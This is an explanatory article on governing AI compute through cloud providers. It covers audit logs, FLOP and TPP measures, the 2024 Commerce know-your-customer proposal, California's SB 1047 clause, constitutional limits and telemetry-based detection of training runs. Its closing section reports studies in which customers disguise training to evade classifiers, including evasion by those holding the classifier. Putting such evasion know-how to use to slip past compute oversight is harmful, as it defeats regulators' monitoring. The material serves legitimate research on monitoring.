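# Conditional access to AI computing power: cloud gating and infrastructure audit logs

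## How AI computing power is rented, measured and logged

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. For large models, it comes from accelerators, which are chips built for AI calculations, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia. Data centres house thousands of these chips. Many organisations that use accelerators rent them over a network, and the companies that rent them out can set conditions, ask customers to identify themselves, keep records of how the machines run, and end the service. Since 2023, US officials and AI governance researchers have tried to use this control for public purposes by making access to large amounts of compute depend on the customer's identity, the data centre's own records or safety tests. The extent to which this is possible depends on who owns the machines and what their operator can observe.

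### Training, inference and linked chips

A modern AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, software repeatedly runs the model on a large body of data and adjusts the weights to improve its outputs. Inference means using the finished model, with its weights fixed, to answer new requests. Both consist mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which can be split into a vast number of small multiplications and additions. An accelerator does many of these at once.

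A training run of 10^26 operations, a size that US policy has used as a reporting threshold, would take a single Nvidia H100 chip more than 9,000 years at a third of its peak speed. Developers therefore spread such runs over tens of thousands of chips. Each chip holds only part of the calculation, so the chips must keep exchanging intermediate results over a very fast network. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of cloud companies as intermediaries for regulators, said that a large training run needed its chips in one place with the technology of the time.

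A single inference request takes far less arithmetic than training, but inference also fills data centres, because a large model's weights can exceed the 80 gigabytes of memory on one H100 and a popular service answers many requests at once. In 2025, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half its compute for research and training and about half for inference, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry's hardware.

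### Who stands between the chip and the user

Several companies may be involved in supplying a chip before anyone trains a model on it. The chip maker often sells to a server assembler, which delivers finished machines to their owner. That owner may be a hyperscaler (one of the few companies with the largest fleets of data centres) or a smaller cloud company that specialises in GPUs, such as CoreWeave. Another company may own the building, and outside investors sometimes own a share of the machines. The cloud company then rents capacity to a customer or to a reseller, which rents or buys capacity and sells it on. When capacity is resold, the original provider may not know who the final user is. Resale is a normal business practice. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that Microsoft rents capacity from smaller GPU clouds and passes it on to its own customers.

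Ownership is concentrated, and increasingly so. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024, by the count in Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. The count is in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak speed with that of H100. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts the total in operation at the end of 2025 at about 16 million. The leading developers used these amounts:

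| Developer | Compute used, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Whose machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Nearly all rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Mostly those of its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Nearly all rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
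| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Mostly those of its parent, Meta, which also rents some |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Mostly its own; the company, formerly xAI, now belongs to SpaceX |

These are estimates based on disclosed power capacity, financial filings and analysts' reports. The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because neither parent company discloses how it divides its chips. The pattern of ownership is more certain than the totals. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic still rented most of their compute in 2026, though Anthropic planned to buy many of Google's accelerators. SpaceX has begun renting capacity to Anthropic and Google. Some providers therefore compete with their customers, which complicates any rule requiring a provider to look closely at what a customer is doing.

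### Forms of supply and what the operator sees

Cloud companies sell compute in several forms. In infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents servers, storage and networking and runs its own software on either a virtual machine or a bare-metal server. In a managed service, the operator also runs some of the software, while in colocation the customer supplies its own hardware. What the operator can observe depends on how much of the machine it controls.

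| Form | What the customer gets | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Use of a model or platform that the operator runs | Potentially the requests and outputs themselves, within the limits of contract and privacy law |
| Virtual machine | A whole server or a slice of one, behind the operator's control software | Account, hours, power, network traffic and, with existing tools, how busy the accelerators are |
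| Bare-metal server | A whole server, with all its software in the customer's hands | Account, hours, power and network traffic; readings from inside the accelerators are hard to obtain |
| Colocation | Space, electricity and cooling for the customer's own servers | The tenant's identity, the electricity meter, who enters the building, and traffic volume if the landlord supplies the connection |
| Self-owned cluster | Its own machines | Everything, but operator and user are the same company |

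The two forms of IaaS differ in whether the provider runs a hypervisor, software that divides a physical server into virtual ones, keeps customers apart, and lets the provider observe activity from beneath the customer's operating system. A bare-metal server has no hypervisor, although the provider still controls the network around it. The difference matters most for large training runs, which normally use whole servers and so do not need a hypervisor to share them. Providers can therefore have the least visibility into the chips used by the customers who most interest regulators.

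A developer with its own cluster has no independent provider to check it. It still has logs, probably better ones than a cloud provider's, but it would be reporting on itself. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that developer and provider then have an incentive to collude, and they compare the problem to that of corporations that run their own banks. Instead of relying on the provider, they propose prudential regulation, whistleblower protection or direct inspection. They also insist that a company should not escape oversight by labelling its use of compute "internal". According to the figures above, this concerns three of the five largest American developers, which mainly use their own machines or those of a parent company.

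### Measuring use and measuring chips

Two units recur in laws and licences. One counts the work that chips have done, and the other rates how fast a chip is.

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The total for a job follows from a simple product:

FLOP used = number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips actually reach. Chips lose time waiting for data and for one another, so it is always below 100%. Take 60,000 H100s that run for 90 days at 34% utilisation. The University of Tübingen's *H100* specification page lists a peak of 1,979 trillion operations a second for 16-bit numbers "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros, and half of that, about 989.5 trillion, without it. Ninety days are 7,776,000 seconds. The product is:

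60,000 × 989.5 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

Heim and colleagues use the same cluster to illustrate what it takes to reach 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's since-revoked Executive Order 14110. By the formula, the cluster would exceed that threshold by more than half, and about 38,000 chips would be enough to reach it.

A provider knows the number of chips and the hours from its billing records and the peak speed from the manufacturer's data sheet, but it must measure or assume utilisation. If it assumes 100%, the cluster in the example could have performed at most 4.6 × 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, about three times the likelier figure. The limit also depends on the number format, since an H100 runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers. Billing data therefore give an upper limit, which Heim and colleagues call the theoretical compute budget.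 For an empirical estimate, the provider needs hardware readings, such as the accelerator's instruction counts, the flow of data to and from its memory, or its power draw. Power draw is the easiest of these to obtain but the least exact, because it is not proportional to the number of operations. Even a perfect count covers everything the customer ran, so it gives only an upper limit for any single job.

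Total processing performance (TPP) is the US export-control measure of a chip's speed. Its definition appears in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule from the office of the Commerce Department that administers those controls:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length of the numbers

For an H100 at 16 bits this is 989.5 × 16, or about 15,800. At 8 bits the speed doubles and the bit length halves, so the result is the same. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (Institute for Progress, 2025) explains that shorter numbers make a chip faster but increase calculation errors. A measure based on speed alone would favor whichever chip used the shortest format, and multiplying by bit length corrects for this. When formats give different results, the highest one counts. The rule also excludes the sparsity shortcut, which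 would double the H100's score.

The 2023 rule set its main threshold at a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. A lower threshold of 1,600 applied to chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area of silicon, and the H100's TPP is almost ten times that. The unit is still in use. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security opened case-by-case licensing for exports to China of certain chips with a TPP below 21,000. Under the export regulations, as reprinted by CustomsMobile, exporters calculate the TPP of a shipment or cluster by adding up the values of the individual chips, so a thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of about 15.8 million. TPP measures how fast hardware can compute, regardless of how long it runs, so a regulator who wants to know how much training a customer has done needs FLOP.

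### What an ordinary log contains

An infrastructure-level audit log records who used which machines, when and how heavily. The data centre or its hardware makes this record separately from the customer's software. Providers already hold most of this information because they need it to bill customers, find faults and detect fraud. No major provider publishes exactly how it meters its customers. Heim and colleagues inferred what providers usually record from the privacy policies of large and small providers and from six interviews with commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024.

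The account record holds names, billing addresses, payment details, the IP addresses from which users connect, login times and the devices they use. It is the easiest part to fake, since much of it is whatever the customer chose to enter or display. Usage records are much harder to fake because the provider itself records which machines it assigned and for how many hours. Providers also collect telemetry, which is measurements taken from machines as they run, including power draw and the traffic between servers, and they meter data entering and leaving the cluster. Some record how busy each accelerator is. A customer can distort these readings by running a job in an unusual way, but this usually makes the job slower and more expensive.

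Usage logs do not contain the customer's code, training data or run settings. Providers design their services so that staff cannot ordinarily retain or inspect this material, and their terms allow access only with permission, for maintenance or when the law requires it. A log can show that a particular account ran 5,000 accelerators at full load for a month, but it does not record their purpose. To find out whether they were training a chatbot or modelling proteins, the provider must ask the customer or infer it from the telemetry. Attestation, in which hardware signs a statement about the software it is running, may one day let customers prove more about their workloads without revealing confidential details.

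### Gating and the four roles of a provider

Access gating means letting customers use compute only while they meet stated conditions. The provider checks the customer against the conditions, grants an agreed amount of compute, records its use, compares the record with the conditions and with what the customer declared, and withdraws access if it finds a problem.

The ability to withdraw access distinguishes renting computing power from selling chips. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a comment to the Commerce Department on its export rules, pointed out that a chip exporter controls the first sale but little after it, and cannot see or stop what the buyer does with the chips. A cloud provider supplies computing power continuously and can reduce it or shut it off at any time. Shutting it off stops further computation but does not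 recall a trained model that the customer has already copied elsewhere, a limit the comparison does not address. Gating that relies on late review may therefore take effect only after the model has been copied.

Heim and colleagues divide the provider's part into four roles. Their terms are useful for describing actual schemes, which rarely assign all four. As a securer, the provider protects the model and the customer's data from theft. They judge that ordinary security practice can stop opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. As a record keeper, the provider collects and stores information about customers and their use of machines. This role doesn't require it to analyse the records or send them to anyone, though a law may add a separate duty to report to a government.

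A verifier actively tests whether customers are who they claim to be and whether their use matches what they declared. Identity checks, known in banking and now in cloud policy as know-your-customer (KYC) checks, look feasible to the authors for the small number of customers who rent at the largest scale, as do estimates of total compute. In 2024, a verifier could not confirm that a developer had run a particular safety evaluation without looking at the developer's code or data. An enforcer restricts or ends access, based on its own findings or on information from the authorities. Any provider can easily close an account, but blocking one model while the rest of the customer's work continues is much harder, because the provider would first have to recognise the model among workloads it cannot read.

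## Identifying cloud customers by law: the 2024 Commerce proposal and California's SB 1047

Cloud companies hold their customers' names and payment details, but no general American law requires them to check that the names are real. In 2024 the Commerce Department and the California legislature each tried to require such checks. Neither measure took effect, but the two texts set out what a provider might have to ask, record and report. The idea of applying such checks to AI came from banking.

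### A banking rule for compute

American banks must identify their customers and the people who own them, look more closely at risky accounts, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed similar duties for companies that supply compute. One reason was a gap in export controls that let Chinese companies rent restricted chips over a network even though they could not buy them. Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on such rentals because they thought it would be hard to enforce and would reduce American cloud companies' market share.

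Their scheme would apply only above a threshold of total operations, set at first near the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which only a handful of models had then reached. Providers would set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold, and would end access at 100% if the customer had not passed the checks. Egan and Heim note that developing a model may take two to four times the compute of the training run itself, so a customer could cross the threshold even if its largest model stayed well below it.

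The checks go further than a typical cloud sign-up form. A company would supply proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of its directors. It would also identify its beneficial owners, meaning the individuals who exercise substantial control over it or own at least 25% of it, and give their dates of birth, nationalities, home addresses and government identity numbers. The provider would compare these details with official registries, ask in general terms what the compute was for, and look into any rental of it to others. It would then watch for use that did not fit the stated purpose, such as a pattern typical of training when the customer had declared inference.

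Providers would report only customers who matched a "high-risk" profile written by the government. Possible signs include being on the Entity List (the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need special licences), having directors with ties to a country of concern, or having money of unclear origin. Requesting far more compute than today's leading models need would also count, so the scheme could alert officials to an unusually ambitious developer of any nationality.

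Egan and Heim also drew warnings from banking. Regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied until the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000. Reports then rose sharply, but customers became more evasive, and some split their transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting line. Cloud customers could similarly split a training run. American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on compliance in 2022. Egan and Heim expected a much lighter burden for compute because a high threshold would affect few customers and the providers were rich, but the Commerce Department's proposed identity checks had no such threshold.

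### The Commerce Department's proposal

In January 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposal that combined two presidential orders with different purposes. President Trump's *Executive Order 13984* (2021) dealt with foreign hackers who rent American servers, attack from them and move on before investigators can trace them. It directed the department to propose rules requiring IaaS providers to verify their foreign customers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 extended the planned rules to large AI training runs and foreign resellers. Both orders relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president restrict foreign transactions during a declared emergency.

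The identity checks would apply to accounts of any size, including free trials, because a hacker may need only one cheap server. Each provider would write a customer identification programme. It would collect every applicant's name, address, source of payment, email address and telephone number, and use them to determine which customers were foreign. It would then verify foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners until it had a "reasonable belief" that it knew who they were. Providers could choose their own methods and would write their own rules for restricting or closing accounts they could not verify. The bureau left out national identity numbers because it considered them unduly burdensome, so the checks on large customers were weaker than those Egan and Heim wanted.

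For foreign customers, the provider would also log the IP addresses used to access or administer the account, and the date and time of each access. It would keep these logs, and evidence of how it had verified the customer, for two years after the account was closed or last used. The access logs were the part of the proposal closest to an infrastructure-level audit log. They would have shown who connected and when, but not how many accelerators the customer used or how heavily.

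Providers would certify their programmes to the department each year, reporting how many customers they had, who their foreign resellers were, and how many foreign accounts remained unverified. If officials asked for a copy of a programme, the provider would have ten days to supply it. A provider with an approved scheme for preventing abuse could be exempted from the identity rules, but would still have to report AI training.

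The Bureau of Industry and Security estimated that checking one new account would take about 20 minutes and cost $39. It assumed that each firm would open between 100 and 1,000 such accounts a year, which looks low for a large cloud company that offers free trials worldwide. It also estimated that the proposal would affect between 25 and 1,837 firms. The upper figure included every American telecommunications reseller, most of which probably do not resell cloud services.

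#### Resellers and training runs

American resellers would have had the same duties as other American providers. The bureau had no direct authority over foreign resellers, so it planned to regulate them through their American suppliers. A US provider could sell to a foreign reseller only if the reseller ran a customer identification programme of the same standard. If the provider had evidence that the reseller was failing to do so, it would take steps to close the account, and if it knew that the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The provider would still depend largely on what the reseller told it, so a reseller could conceal end users of the kind at issue in the Megaspeed case. The bureau could not estimate how many foreign resellers there were, because only the providers knew. It also decided that a foreign subsidiary of an American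 cloud company did not count as a US provider.

The AI provisions concerned foreign customers who trained a large model "with potential capabilities that could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". A provider would have had to report such a transaction within 15 days of it taking place or of learning about it. The report would have identified the customer and given the estimated number of operations, the start and end dates, and the type of accelerator. It would also have described how the customer protected the model's weights and any security breaches in the previous four years. Only the customer would know much of this, so the provider would have had to ask for it.

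The bureau gave examples to close some loopholes. An American company that invested in a foreign developer by giving it cloud credits would have to report if it had reason to believe that the developer would use them for a covered model. If an American company trained such a model for a foreign client on machines in someone else's building, the company, not the building's owner, would have to report the run.

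The proposal did not specify which models counted. The bureau planned to publish the technical conditions later and said that they might include an amount of training compute. Until then, Order 14110's provisional test covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations on a cluster in one data centre capable of 10^20 operations a second. The reporting duty depended on "knowledge", which the bureau defined to include awareness of a high probability and deliberate avoidance of the facts. A provider therefore did not have to read its customers' data, but it risked breaching the duty if it ignored an order for tens of thousands of linked chips.

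#### Cutting off a customer or a country

Order 13984 also allowed the commerce secretary to impose "special measures". The secretary could ban or restrict accounts held by a particular foreign person, or by anyone in a foreign country where many people used or resold American cloud services for cyberattacks. Before acting, the secretary would consult other departments and weigh the harm to American providers and legitimate business. A measure would last up to a year unless renewed.

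This power was aimed at hacking, and neither training a large model nor failing a safety test would have triggered it. Providers would have had at least 180 days to comply, and the Bureau of Industry and Security said that hackers quickly move between rented servers, so the measure suited a long dispute with a reseller or a government better than an attack in progress. The ordinary penalties were up to $250,000 (adjusted for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction for a civil violation, and up to 20 years in prison for a wilful one.

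### Comments and what remains in 2026

The Commerce Department had asked for comments on Order 13984 in September 2021 and received 21. Many supported record-keeping across a wide range of services, but most expected substantial costs, and some predicted that customers would leave for foreign clouds. The sharpest criticism was that identity checks might not stop the people they were meant for. In letters from that round cited in *Compute Monitoring* (Lu 2025, *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*), industry and think-tank commenters warned that attackers could use stolen documents, hide behind shell companies or buy accounts already verified by someone else. Some commenters wanted exemptions as a reward for good security, while others thought exemptions would defeat the order's purpose.

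The Bureau of Industry and Security responded to the complaints about cost by letting each provider design its own procedures. It did not solve the problem of bought accounts, although the log of IP addresses might help investigators notice a change of user. The comments that raised these problems came two years before Executive Order 14110, so they did not address reports on AI training. The comment period for the 2024 text closed in April 2024.

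President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. This removed the basis for the training-run reports and the explicit instruction to make foreign resellers verify their customers. Order 13984 remained in force, and in 2026 the president again extended the national emergency behind it. The department can therefore still require American providers to identify foreign customers, keep records and apply special measures. It might also be able to impose part of the reseller requirement, since Order 13984 refers to verifying any foreign "lessee or sub-lessee".

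The Commerce Department does not appear to have used these powers. Lu still called the rule a draft in late 2025, and no final version seems to have followed. In November 2026 the department instead turned to export controls on remote use, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### California's clause on computing clusters

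SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024, is best known for the safety duties it would have placed on AI developers. A shorter clause covered companies that operate computing clusters. It would have applied whenever a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model", defined for the bill's first years as one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The bill used the high threshold that Egan and Heim had recommended and that Commerce had not used for identity checks. The clause applied regardless of nationality, so an American developer would have faced the same questions as a foreign one.

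| | Commerce proposal | SB 1047 clause |
|---|---|---|
| Customers to verify | Foreign customers of any size | Any customer using enough compute to train a covered model |
| Identity details | Name, address, source of payment, email, telephone, beneficial owners | Identity, source of payment, email, telephone |
| Purpose | Only through reports on training runs | Business purpose, and whether the customer intends to train a covered model |
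| Access records | IP addresses, with the date and time of each access | The same |
| Retention | Two years after the account's closure or last use | Seven years |
| Who receives information | The Commerce Department, through yearly certifications, reports and requests | The state attorney general, on request |
| Cutting off access | On the commerce secretary's decision, after a finding about cyberattacks | The operator must be able to shut down promptly everything the customer uses to train or run models |

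An operator would have had to repeat the identity check and the assessment of purpose each time a customer used that much compute again. The shutdown requirement was also new. The operator would have had to be able to stop the customer's work, but the clause did not specify what event would require it to do so.

The bill's definition of a cluster left a gap. It covered machines linked at more than 100 gigabits a second with a theoretical maximum of at least 10^20 operations a second, the same figures as in Order 14110. Reaching that maximum takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit speed, or about 50,500 at their 8-bit speed. But the 38,000 H100s in the earlier example can perform 10^26 operations in 90 days. Unless officials had counted the sparsity shortcut toward the maximum, the operator of that smaller cluster could have rented it out for a covered training run without asking the customer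 anything.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected to its focus on the largest and most expensive models because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He did not object to the clause on identifying cloud customers, but the veto blocked it too.

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law a year later. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It does not require cloud companies to identify customers, log their access or be able to shut them down. The only compute provision it kept from SB 1047 was a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would widen access to compute. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also regulates developers but not their cloud suppliers.

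### Constitutional limits on compelled records

If either proposal had become law, providers or customers might have challenged it under the US Constitution. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel or restrict speech. Lu argues that the outcome under either amendment depends on whether officials want records about a customer's use of compute or access to what the customer is computing.

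#### Searches

Usage records have little privacy protection. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that callers had no privacy right in the numbers they dialled, because they gave those numbers to a telephone company that recorded them for its own business. Lower courts have applied the same reasoning to IP addresses. Lu expects this reasoning to extend to usage logs and the amount of compute a customer buys, which would cover nearly everything on the two lists above.

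In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to apply this principle to the location histories that phone companies collect, because these reveal so much about a person's life. Lu uses the case to defend the privacy of data stored in the cloud. A customer might also cite it against telemetry detailed enough for analysts to work out what the customer was building.

Lu thinks customers have a much stronger claim to privacy in the training data and models themselves, especially when they have encrypted them. Lu compares encryption to a locked container, which the police ordinarily need a warrant to open, and also cites *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the Supreme Court required a warrant to search an arrested person's phone. The law professor Orin Kerr disputed the container comparison in 2001, arguing that encrypting a message is more like writing it in a foreign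 language, and that the Fourth Amendment has never stopped the government from translating what it already holds. Lu and other commentators reply that nobody can guess a well-made key, whereas anyone can learn a language. Courts have not settled the question for encrypted data in the cloud.

A provider might try to avoid the problem by writing consent into its terms of service, but courts disagree about whether this works. In *United States v. Bohannon* (2020), a federal court in California held that a Microsoft customer had consented to file scanning by accepting the company's terms. In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a federal appeals court found that customers kept their privacy rights in their emails even though the provider's terms let it access them.

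Another defence is that the Fourth Amendment binds the government, and applies to a private company only when the company acts as the government's agent. The closest precedents concern images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online services to report such images when they find them but does not require them to search, and in *United States v. Miller* (2020) an appeals court therefore held that Google had not acted as an agent when it scanned a customer's files. Lu thinks the Commerce proposal would pass the same test because it required providers to report only training runs they knew about.

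That reading is a little generous to the proposal. Providers would have had to tell the department each year what tools they used to detect large training runs, and the definition of knowledge included deliberately avoiding the facts. A company without such tools would have felt some pressure to acquire them. That pressure would matter most if detection involved opening customers' files. If the provider looked only at its own billing records, *Smith* would probably protect the practice anyway.

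When a company's software flags a file as suspicious and no employee looks at it, an investigator who opens the file may learn more than the company did. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), one appeals court held that opening such files went beyond the company's own search, while other appeals courts have allowed it in similar cases. Depending on the part of the country, the government might therefore need a warrant to examine the data behind an automatic alert about a training run.

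#### Compelled speech

A reporting requirement is a form of compelled speech. Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the government may require businesses to disclose information that is purely factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome to provide. Lu considers requirements to report names, payment details, chip-hours and the date of a training run safe under this test. But a provider that cannot see a model would be giving an opinion if it had to judge whether the model could help hackers, and courts might then apply a stricter standard.

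Lu's objection is a fair criticism of the Commerce proposal's wording, but the bureau could have addressed it. Under the draft definition, a model counted if it met technical conditions that the bureau was to publish. If those conditions had been only a number of operations, providers would have reported an estimate without having to give an opinion. Lu's criticism would have applied in full if the conditions had described what the model could do.

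Lu's most serious First Amendment objection is to a law that would force providers to build a way around their own encryption. Amazon, Microsoft and Google sell services in which the customer holds the keys and the provider cannot read the data. To inspect such a workload, a provider would have to write new software. Appeals courts have treated the source code of encryption programs as protected speech, notably in *Junger v. Daley* (2000). Lu also argues that a compelled backdoor would make providers contradict their public promises of privacy. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to write software to unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone by other means, and the court never ruled on Apple's argument.

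Other scholars reply that code that only performs a function is not speech. Lu answers that a provider's encryption both performs a function and expresses a position on privacy, so a general backdoor would need a compelling justification and a narrow design. The backdoor would be hard to defend as narrow because it would expose every customer's data to find a few dangerous projects, whose owners could add their own encryption.

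Neither the Commerce proposal nor SB 1047 required decryption, so this objection would apply only to a more intrusive law. Lu recommends that legislators keep to objective measures of use, but acknowledges that the scheme may be less useful if regulators receive less information.

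## Inferring what a customer is running from power, network and billing data

The objective measures of use that Lu recommends come largely from records that cloud companies already keep. In 2024 Heim and colleagues claimed that providers could use these records to work out what type of job a large customer was running and how much compute it used. Researchers have since tested parts of this claim, sometimes against a simulated customer who disguises a training run. They have been better at identifying the type of job than at estimating the amount of compute, and they tested much smaller systems than the clusters that concern regulators.

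### Signals that separate types of work

Workload classification means inferring from telemetry what kind of job is running. Pre-training is a model's initial training run, and fine-tuning trains the result further on a smaller set of data, for example to improve its answers in one field. Accelerators also run inference and non-AI programs such as physics simulations, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The typical patterns look like this:

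| Signal | Pre-training | Fine-tuning | Inference | Non-AI computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked chips | Tens of thousands on one fast network for the largest models | Usually far fewer | Many separate groups, each holding a copy of the model | From one chip to a large cluster |
| Utilisation over time | High and steady for weeks | Steady, but for a shorter time | Rises and falls with demand | Depends on the program |
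| Traffic between chips | Regular bursts across the whole cluster | Regular bursts across fewer chips | Mostly within each group | Heavy in some simulations, light in mining |
| Power | A regular cycle, about once a second | A similar cycle, slower and with deeper dips | Uneven, with no shared rhythm | No common pattern |
| Traffic in and out | Little during the run | Little during the run | A constant flow of requests and answers | Depends on the program |

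A provider knows the number of chips before the job starts, because the customer has to order them. It also knows which machines can communicate with one another. A popular chatbot may need as many chips as a training run, but it handles each user's request separately, so the chips can work in small independent groups.

In training, by contrast, all the chips must combine their results before starting the next step, which produces the bursts of traffic. It also produces the power cycle, since a chip uses less electricity while exchanging results than while calculating. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this cycle with a power drop of about 30% during the exchange.

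Inference also has phases, with a chip drawing a short burst of power while the model reads a prompt and less while it writes the answer. But thousands of requests start at different moments, so their combined power draw is smoother. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) cites measurements from cloud data centres in which the synchronised peaks of training left only about 3% of the rated power unused, compared with about 21% for inference.

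No single signal is enough to identify what a customer is running. An inference job that works through a stored collection of documents can run as steadily as training, and some scientific simulations also keep thousands of linked chips busy. Number formats can help distinguish AI programs from these simulations, because AI programs mostly use numbers with fewer bits than scientific programs do. Accelerators can count operations by format, but Heim and colleagues say that collecting these counts for an individual customer would be unusual and that providers would have to explain it in their terms of service.

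One proposed procedure would make it easier to infer what a customer is running. The provider identifies the few types of cluster it offers that could train a leading model, runs known jobs on them and records the resulting patterns. It then asks each customer who rents such a cluster to declare the job, and checks whether the telemetry matches the patterns recorded for that kind of job. If the match is poor, the provider questions the customer before reporting anything. It would have to rerun the known jobs periodically because new chips and training methods change the patterns.

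### Experiments with ordinary jobs

*The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (2022) was an early public test. It invited researchers to classify AI training jobs by model design, using hand-labelled measurements from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Supercloud computing cluster. Heim and colleagues report that classifiers trained on these data distinguished ten model designs with 95% accuracy. A regulator needs to know whether a classifier can separate training from inference. The challenge did not test this, because all the labelled jobs were training jobs.

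Heim and colleagues also doubted that the accuracy would carry over to a commercial cloud. The researchers had generated most of the labelled data by running the jobs themselves, which probably made the software more uniform than in ordinary use. They had also used few kinds of hardware. Even a 5% error rate might be too high if each error meant reporting an innocent customer to the government.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, June 2026) comes closer to a cloud provider's situation. Rahman and Tajdari took nine readings from each GPU once a second, including its power draw, temperature, memory use and traffic with the rest of the server. Nvidia's standard management software supplies these readings without slowing the job. By contrast, WAVE, a more detailed monitoring system they cite, adds at least 1,200% to a job's running time.

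They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia GPU, using one to eight GPUs at a time. Of these, 867 were training runs (421 of them disguised), 352 were inference and 185 were other work. Their classifier was a random forest of 400 decision trees, which vote on whether a stretch of telemetry came from training. It classified 98.2% of half-minute stretches correctly, missing about 1% of the training and mistaking about 3% of the non-training work for training. When they trained it on eight GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it still classified more than 99% of ordinary work correctly, so a provider might not need to retrain the classifier for each new chip.

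A 3% false-alarm rate matters because most jobs are innocent. If the classifier misclassified the same share of whole jobs, a provider that checked 10,000 inference jobs would get about 300 false alarms. Watching each job for longer would help only partly, since an inference job that resembles training in one half-minute may well resemble it in the next. The provider can raise the classifier's threshold, but it would then miss more training. It can also check only its largest customers, who are few enough for staff to follow up each alarm.

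The study's main assumption is harder to meet. Rahman and Tajdari assume that a cloud customer controls its own programs but not the operating system or hypervisor beneath them. That is true of a virtual machine, but a customer with a bare-metal server runs the software that reports the readings and could falsify them. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores timing and memory measurements as substitutes. These give statistical signs of how heavily a chip is working without depending on trusted firmware or the manufacturer's counters.

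Another way around the problem is to measure the chip from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 non-AI programs, taking 10 million readings a second. Their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for language models that were not in its training data. Its accuracy hardly fell when they kept only one reading in 256.

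The clearest sign of training was the brief dip in power when the software updates the weights. Gargiulo and Kulp ensured that every training recording contained at least one complete update. A provider could not time its recordings as well and would probably need longer ones. But it owns its servers, so it could fit probes to a sample of them even when the customer controls all the software.

### Customers who disguise training

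A customer can disguise a job by changing how it runs. Rahman and Tajdari tested 20 families of disguise over five rounds, alternately improving the disguises and the classifier. Some disguises imitated cryptocurrency mining or scientific programs, some limited memory use or activity, and others mixed training with inference. A classifier trained only on ordinary jobs caught nearly all the runs under some disguises and none under others. After training on examples of a disguise, the classifier caught it every time.

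A provider will not have examples of every disguise, so the more useful test is how well the classifier detects jobs that use a disguise it was not trained on. It detected 95.2% of these on average when the customer did not know how the classifier worked. For jobs spread over several GPUs, it detected at least 99.6%, because the traffic between the chips provided more evidence. Detection rates were lowest, from 43% to 87%, when customers had a copy of the classifier and designed their jobs to evade it.

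Rahman and Tajdari call this last case a disaster scenario, comparable to a developer stealing the regulator's software. But they have published their classifier, so a provider that used it unchanged would give every customer that advantage. To avoid this, the provider would need to train its own version and keep it secret.

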